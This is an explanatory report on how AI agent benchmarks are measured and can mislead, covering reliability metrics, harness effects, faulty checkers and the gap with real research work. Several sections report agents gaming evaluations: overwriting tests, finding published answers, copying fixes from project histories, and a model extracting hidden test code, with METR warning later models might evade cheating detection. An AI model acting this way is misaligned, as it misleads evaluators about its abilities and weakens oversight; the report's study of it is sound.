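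Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass@k and pass^k scores. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its average, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 50%. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its average is still 50%, but its pass@4 is 94% and its pass^4 is 6%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends comparing pass^k with the value expected from the average, because a large gap shows that the runs are not independent attempts with the same chance of success.

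Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent attempted 89 Terminal-Bench tasks eight times each and succeeded in 51.8% of its runs. It solved 23 tasks every time, 43 some of the time and 23 never. If it had had a 51.8% chance on every task, it would have solved less than 1% of them all eight times, instead of 25.8%. Adding a loop in which the agent repaired its mistakes raised the share of tasks solved every time (pass^8) to 48.3%, while the share solved at least once (pass@8) rose only from 74.2% to 80.9%. The loop could use up to three attempts per task, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

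### Is reliability keeping up?

Even strong agents are less reliable than their best attempts suggest. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on pass@3 (at least one of three attempts succeeds) but 77.1% on pass^3 (all three succeed) across 17 engineering tasks.

The broadest study is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded every instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. For a task with success rate $\hat{p}$, they define consistency as

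$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2,$$

which is 1 if all five runs end the same way and 0.36 if four succeed and one fails.

Most models handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to how instructions were worded. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, models' success rates with reworded instructions range from 76% to 96% of their rates with the original ones. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that when researchers clarified instructions by spelling out what counted as success, agents were more likely to succeed both in a single run and in all three of three runs.

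Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But the study's overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well agents judge their own chances of success, and some of its parts were already close to the maximum for older models. Failing consistently also raises this score. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time but has a consistency of 0.80. Of the other fourteen agents, the four most accurate have a consistency of 0.81 to 0.87 and the rest 0.55 to 0.73, so the best agents are clearly ahead on this measure.

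Other studies find larger gains. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark it covered except HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents tried to diagnose each software failure three times. Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Most of the improvement was therefore in reliability.

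METR's original data support the same conclusion, since the 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon (every 204 days, compared with 207). If the 80% horizon remains four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and both double every 3.6 months as in METR's November results, agents will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length seven to nine months after they reach 50%.

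## Why agent scores can mislead

A benchmark score measures a model working in a particular harness and with a particular budget, even when a leaderboard lists only the model. The tasks and checkers can also be faulty, and agents sometimes find the answers instead of working them out. These problems can make a model look much better or much worse than it is.

### One model in two harnesses

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs, to compare them under equal conditions. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the code and data. The leaderboard's team used its own harness, CORE-Agent. Carlini, who ran the compiler project, later tried several Claude models in Claude Code instead. The table shows scores from the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*, each based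 on one attempt at 45 tasks.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.5 scores lower than the older Opus 4.1 when run in CORE-Agent, but far higher when run in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

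Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, split the variation in such scores into three parts. If $B(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ in harness $H$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}[B(M,H)] = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{harness}} + V_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The model effect is how much scores vary between models after averaging over harnesses, and the harness effect is how much they vary between harnesses after averaging over models. The interaction is the remaining variation, which depends on the particular pairing of model and harness. For the two Opus models in the table, the model and the harness each account for 21% of the variation and the interaction for 58%.

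Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, six leading models in the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But leaderboards rarely repeat a test with the same model and harness, so chance could explain part of a gap like this.

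### Comparing a new harness with a repeat

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), then ran many of the same combinations again. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-benchVerified, repeating the test changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks (the median across comparisons). Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models.

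There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer of the easier tasks in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The limit on response length is a likely cause. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of them failed. On the hardest tasks, however, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

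These results are evidence against a large general effect of the harness, but they don't refute Zhang and colleagues' narrower claim, because the seven models differed greatly in ability. The weakest solved 10 of the hardest tasks in one attempt, and the strongest solved 38.

Other evidence also suggests that CORE-Bench is an extreme case. METR (2026) found in its February measurements of the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's default harnesses. So CORE-Agent was probably an unusually poor fit for Opus 4.5. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three harness settings on AI research tasks and found the same ranking of models in each setting.

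Small differences between models call for the same caution. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents built programs to predict flight delays, and switching to a larger language model changed the result about as much as repeating an identical run did. Liu and Han calculate that a paired comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time.

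### What a higher budget buys

A model's score in the same harness can also change if it gets more tokens, time or reasoning effort. Snorkel AI lists results for GPT-6 Astra in Codex at two effort levels on a test of whether code stays clean through repeated changes. Astra met the strictest standard at 16.3% of the 196 checkpoints with extra-high effort and at 14.8% with medium effort, a difference of three checkpoints. Extra-high effort cost $3.87 per checkpoint, nearly three times the $1.33 for medium effort. The versions of Codex also differed slightly.

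More computation doesn't always improve accuracy. When Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort, the higher setting was no more accurate in 21 of 36 cases, though the models were from 2025. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a Terminal-Bench 2.0 result in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8% with 3.9 million input tokens in one harness and 52.1% with 256.9 million in another.

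Liu and Han found that the harness had a more consistent effect on cost than on success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks.

### Faulty tasks and checkers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a valid test. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the checker should pass a run if and only if the agent completed the task. The researchers applied a checklist based on these conditions to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated the first condition, seven violated the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

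| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes tasks where the agent should refuse a request | A do-nothing agent scores 38%, above a GPT-4o agent's 35% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests of graphics-processor code vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
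| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

Other checkers reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

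The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. For example, one task is based on a change that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

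An agent that failed these 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so if Anthropic used all 500 tasks, the model passed most of the faulty ones. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, or they may have been in its training data.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro found faults that could raise or lower scores. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken. They considered weak tests, which can pass incomplete work, the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks. Other tasks had misleading descriptions or tests that were too strict.

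Some grading errors go unnoticed until agents are good enough to be affected by them. CORE-Bench penalized tiny rounding differences in a few tasks, and nobody noticed while the best agents scored about 20%. After the team corrected such errors by hand and removed an impossible task, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. The leaderboard shows no such correction for the other models, so their scores aren't comparable with the 95%.

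### Answers from training or the internet

OpenAI also dropped SWE-bench Verified because models had seen some of its problems and solutions in training. Its researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the Django login repair described earlier when given part of one sentence. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another repair from the task's ID number alone.

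GPT-5 had the solutions while it asked the questions, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. The audit shows that the models had seen some answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

Agents can also find a benchmark's answers during a test. AssistantBench asks agents to research practical questions on the web. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of these runs and found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers, either in a public copy of the dataset or in a paper. The checker scores such an answer the same as one from real research. The search also showed that a harness supplied with τ-bench had test tasks among the examples in its prompt, so the researchers excluded that harness's results.

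The problem can be much more common in coding tests. When Liu and Han first ran their experiment with web access, the models downloaded the published fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. But blocking the network is not enough if the answer is already in the project's files. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

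### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted cheating. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness.

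| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

An agent's score can depend heavily on how evaluators count runs in which it cheated. Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds once without cheating, fails twice without cheating, and cheats three times. Its success rate is 17% if the cheating runs count as failures, 33% if they are excluded, and 67% if they count as successes. If it cheats in all six runs, excluding them leaves no data for the task. This happened to METR on several of the long tasks for which it most needed data.

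METR already had too few hard tasks to keep its estimates stable after such losses. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes an interview in which METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

Each of the three ways of scoring runs in which the model cheated can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the runs would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, and it may well cheat more when it is stuck. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress.

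METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

METR thinks that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect the cheating rate. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat, which would make their scores easier to interpret. But METR had warned in June that if later models showed much less bad behavior, they might have learned to evade detection.

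### Scores that are too low

Completing a task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different harness or a larger budget. This matters especially when developers use low scores as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

When the context window is small, an agent's score can greatly understate the model's ability. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a coding agent to 20,480 tokens of context and eight minutes per attempt. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks when the harness kept the full conversation. With the same model, it solved 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated work or stalled. Liu and Han found smaller differences between harnesses, but their models had more context available.

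Response limits can have a similar effect. Liu and Han chose 73 tasks on which at least one OpenCode run had ended at the limit, and ran each twice with the original limit and twice with a higher one. Successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher limit, but the difference could be due to chance. METR checks whether a model had enough tokens before publishing its time horizon, to reduce the risk of underestimating the model.

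A model's score can change between two products from the same company. On MBABench 2.0, which asks agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Astra is clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code if we use the Codex score, but level with it if we use the ChatGPT score.

Conflicting instructions also lower scores. AssistantBench's instructions required a blank answer if agents could not find the information, but the harness's instructions required them to write an answer and separately mark the task as unsuccessful. Some models therefore put an explanation in the answer field, which the checker marked wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but did not answer because the prompt included an instruction not to guess. In three of the benchmarks Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents also met an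 obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks, though some of those runs would have failed anyway.

### What a published score should state

To compare models, Zhang and colleagues recommend either running every model in one named harness, which gives a ranking for that harness, or running several models in several harnesses and reporting how the rankings change. Liu and Han add that testers should report any difference between harnesses next to the result of a repeat run. These recommendations, the 2025 checklist and the Sol case suggest that a score should come with the following information.

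| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning effort |
| Harness | Name, version, tools and method of shortening the context |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps and time, and the average cost |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, any tasks left out or changed, and whether agents had internet access |
| Checker | Known errors, and the score of an agent that does nothing |
| Cheating | How testers looked for it and how they counted it |
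| Repeats | Number of attempts, the spread of results, and whether the score is an average or the best attempt |

One of Liu and Han's results comes close to this standard. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, using version 2.1.280 of Claude Code at high effort and without internet access. It solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks, and the first run cost an average of $0.42 per task. Even with these details, a reader can't tell how much the model reproduced from its training data, because the original repairs are public.

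## How agents do on real work

A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a checker, while a real request may have neither. Some of the best evidence on real requests comes from AI companies' studies of how their own researchers use agents. The agents are improving quickly, but they finish much less of this work than METR's time horizons suggest.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated

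In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the estimates for two ranges of task length.

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March | Unassisted success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

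Researchers gave the agents this work to get it done, not to test them, so the tasks had no human completion times or standard checker. For its September report, OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that labels other agents' sessions, to judge whether tasks had succeeded. The company grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would take and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. It updated this method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports may not match.

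Leaving out uncertain sessions can change the success rate a lot. If 35 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 41 clearly fail and 24 are unclear, the success rate is 46% without the unclear sessions, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%. Errors in the time estimates could also put many tasks in the wrong time range, because even METR's experts could be off by a factor of four and OpenAI's ranges are only a factor of two wide.

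Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unassisted on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate. That overstates the failures if agents finished some of the remaining tasks with a person's help, as they often did on longer tasks in the September data.

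The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures show that much depends on that direction, since agents without help finished only about a third of the tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

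### Changes in what people delegate

Unassisted success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the doubling doesn't show that the agents became twice as good.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve serving code. If monitoring makes up 20% of the delegated work and serving code makes up the rest, the overall success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to 50%, the overall rate rises to 52%, although the agents are no better at either kind of task.

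In OpenAI's data, researchers used agents more for every kind of work between January and August, with notable increases in monitoring and technical help. They also delegated more long and high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Separating the effects of better models and better delegation would require success rates for the same kinds of task in both months.

### Naam's horizons of minutes

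Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which also presents internal evidence, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

Naam uses Google's and OpenAI's data to estimate 80% horizons for work inside the two companies, and compares them with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimates from benchmarks that the best models on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

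The success rates in the OpenAI table allow a rough check with METR's formula. Placing each October figure at the geometric middle of its range puts 46% at 170 minutes and 35% at 339 minutes, which is one doubling apart. The slope is therefore

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.46.$$

The resulting curve crosses 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. But the curve uses no data from tasks shorter than two hours, so the 80% horizon is an extrapolation. The 50% horizon is better supported because the curve crosses 50% at about 133 minutes, which is within the range of the data.

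The gap between benchmarks and real work is smaller at a 50% success rate, but still large. In November, METR found that recent models can finish tasks about a working week long. This suggests a horizon of around 40 hours, 18 times the estimate from OpenAI's data.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Naam calculates the benchmark horizons by converting scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and acknowledges the objection that this may not be the ideal measure. The size of the gap also depends on which models are compared. Using the best models of September 1 instead of the matching models widens the gap with OpenAI from 33 times to 133 times, with no change in the internal data. Also, 26.7 hours is close to the length of the longest task in METR's January set, and the set had few tasks near that length to support an estimate.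 However, the eighteenfold gap at 50% does not depend on the index, so the conversion can't be the whole explanation.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much more. Unlike METR's self-contained tasks, a researcher's request may depend on a large private codebase, earlier conversations and unwritten preferences. The human times may not be comparable either. If a job would take an outsider six hours but would take the researcher who requested it two hours, it counts as six hours by METR's method but could count as two in OpenAI's data.

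A gap this large between kinds of work is also not unusual. With METR's method, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. But this supports Naam's main point, because if horizons vary this much, a trend measured on benchmarks can't show how long a task agents can handle in a research lab.

Another possible explanation is that some requests are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete without asking questions. METR tries to remove such tasks, but ordinary work includes them. If a share $u$ of requests is impossible, the success rate on the rest is the measured rate divided by $1-u$. The table repeats the calculation from OpenAI's October figures for three values of $u$.

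| Share of impossible requests | 50% horizon for the rest | 80% horizon for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

If one request in five were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 2.7 times as long, which would still leave about a 12-fold gap instead of a 33-fold one. An agent that works with people should also recognize an impossible request and say so, but a plain success rate does not reward this.

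Anthropic may also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would understate what the best agents can do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the estimate can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of unassisted success.

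METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment, though, and faster progress on benchmarks doesn't show how often an agent completes an employee's request. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is an exception. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants every leading company to publish data like OpenAI's.

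Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. The March and October figures also suggest a growing gap. METR's formula gives the following estimates for those two months.

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

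The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown nearly fourfold. The 80% horizon barely changed, but two success rates are too few to measure it well. Changes in delegation also affect both horizon estimates. On these figures, agents are improving quickly at real work, but more slowly than on METR's tasks and from a much lower starting point.

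### Tasks that require judgment

Software can't check the results of many research tasks, so METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers, who specialize in such evaluations, judged that none of the designs would be useful to them. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

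Results on evaluation design have still improved. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for a researcher to use. For example, an evaluation might have clear instructions and working code but measure something METR already knows how to measure.

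Results like these are hard to turn into a trend. An expert has to read each answer, so large samples are expensive, and experts may disagree. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If none of ten designs were useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26%, using a 95% confidence limit. If none of 30 were useful, the limit would be 10%. Matt Putz, who worked on the update by Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

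OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints in interviews for the November report, criticizing their agents' research judgment and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas. The agents' weak judgment may be partly due to training, since reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results can be checked reliably.

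### Code that passes the tests but needs more work

Even code that passes its tests may not be ready to use. The people who maintain a project also want code that is readable, documented, consistent with the rest of the project and covered by new tests.

In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but METR judged that none of the passing code it reviewed was ready to merge. Common problems included missing tests, poor documentation and low code quality.

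In a second METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. METR adjusted this estimate because maintainers also rejected some of the original human fixes.

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the rejection rates are probably lower now. The agents also got only one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. Many of the faults were probably fixable, but someone had to find them first, in tasks the benchmark had already counted as solved.

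### What heavy use shows

OpenAI's researchers use agents more and more, despite their complaints. The table combines figures from the September and November reports. The dollar values are what the computation would have cost at OpenAI's public prices.

| Measure of daily use | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |
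| Agent running time per researcher | 3.1 eight-hour days | 5.7 eight-hour days |

A researcher can accumulate 5.7 days of agent work in one day by running several agents at the same time. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents. Nobody can follow four agents step by step, so the researcher's job shifts to describing each task well enough for an agent to begin, then checking the results as they arrive.

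Usage is weak evidence of success. An agent that spends six hours on a wrong approach adds as much running time as one that solves the problem in six hours. The dollar figures also rise when researchers choose more expensive models or a new harness uses more tokens. The figures for OpenAI's own staff value the computation at its public price, which is not necessarily what the company pays.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. This suggests that researchers find the agents very useful, even though the agents finish fewer than half of the longer tasks alone. An incomplete solution can still save time if the researcher can spot the problem quickly. But the question was hypothetical, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

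### Why more code need not mean more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

The unchanged reversal rate is evidence against a large increase in obviously broken code, but it doesn't measure whether working code is hard to maintain. Developers can also easily inflate a count of pull requests by splitting one change into two, once management has set a target for output. The study shows that developers submitted more changes without a higher reversal rate, but it doesn't show that customers got twice as much from the software.

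MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

A simple model shows how so much extra code could lead to so few extra releases. Suppose writing code takes up a share $s$ of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part $k$ times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

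$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}.$$

A 180% increase in coding activity corresponds to $k = 2.8$. If writing code takes 36% of the time, the formula gives 1.30, or 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. The remaining time goes to deciding what to build, reviewing changes, testing them with other systems and fixing problems that users report. The 36% was chosen to match the result, not measured, and extra code could also go into abandoned projects or larger releases.

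OpenAI expects the same pattern in AI research. According to its September report, the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power is another limit, because an agent can propose ten experiments in minutes but the company may have the chips to run only two.

Checking is already a bottleneck in some places. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Further corrections followed later that month.

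Downloads depend on how much time users have and how many problems they need to solve. A new release increases neither, so two similar programs may divide the same audience. Counts of releases and downloads also omit some useful software with only one user, such as a script that an agent writes to clean up a single spreadsheet.
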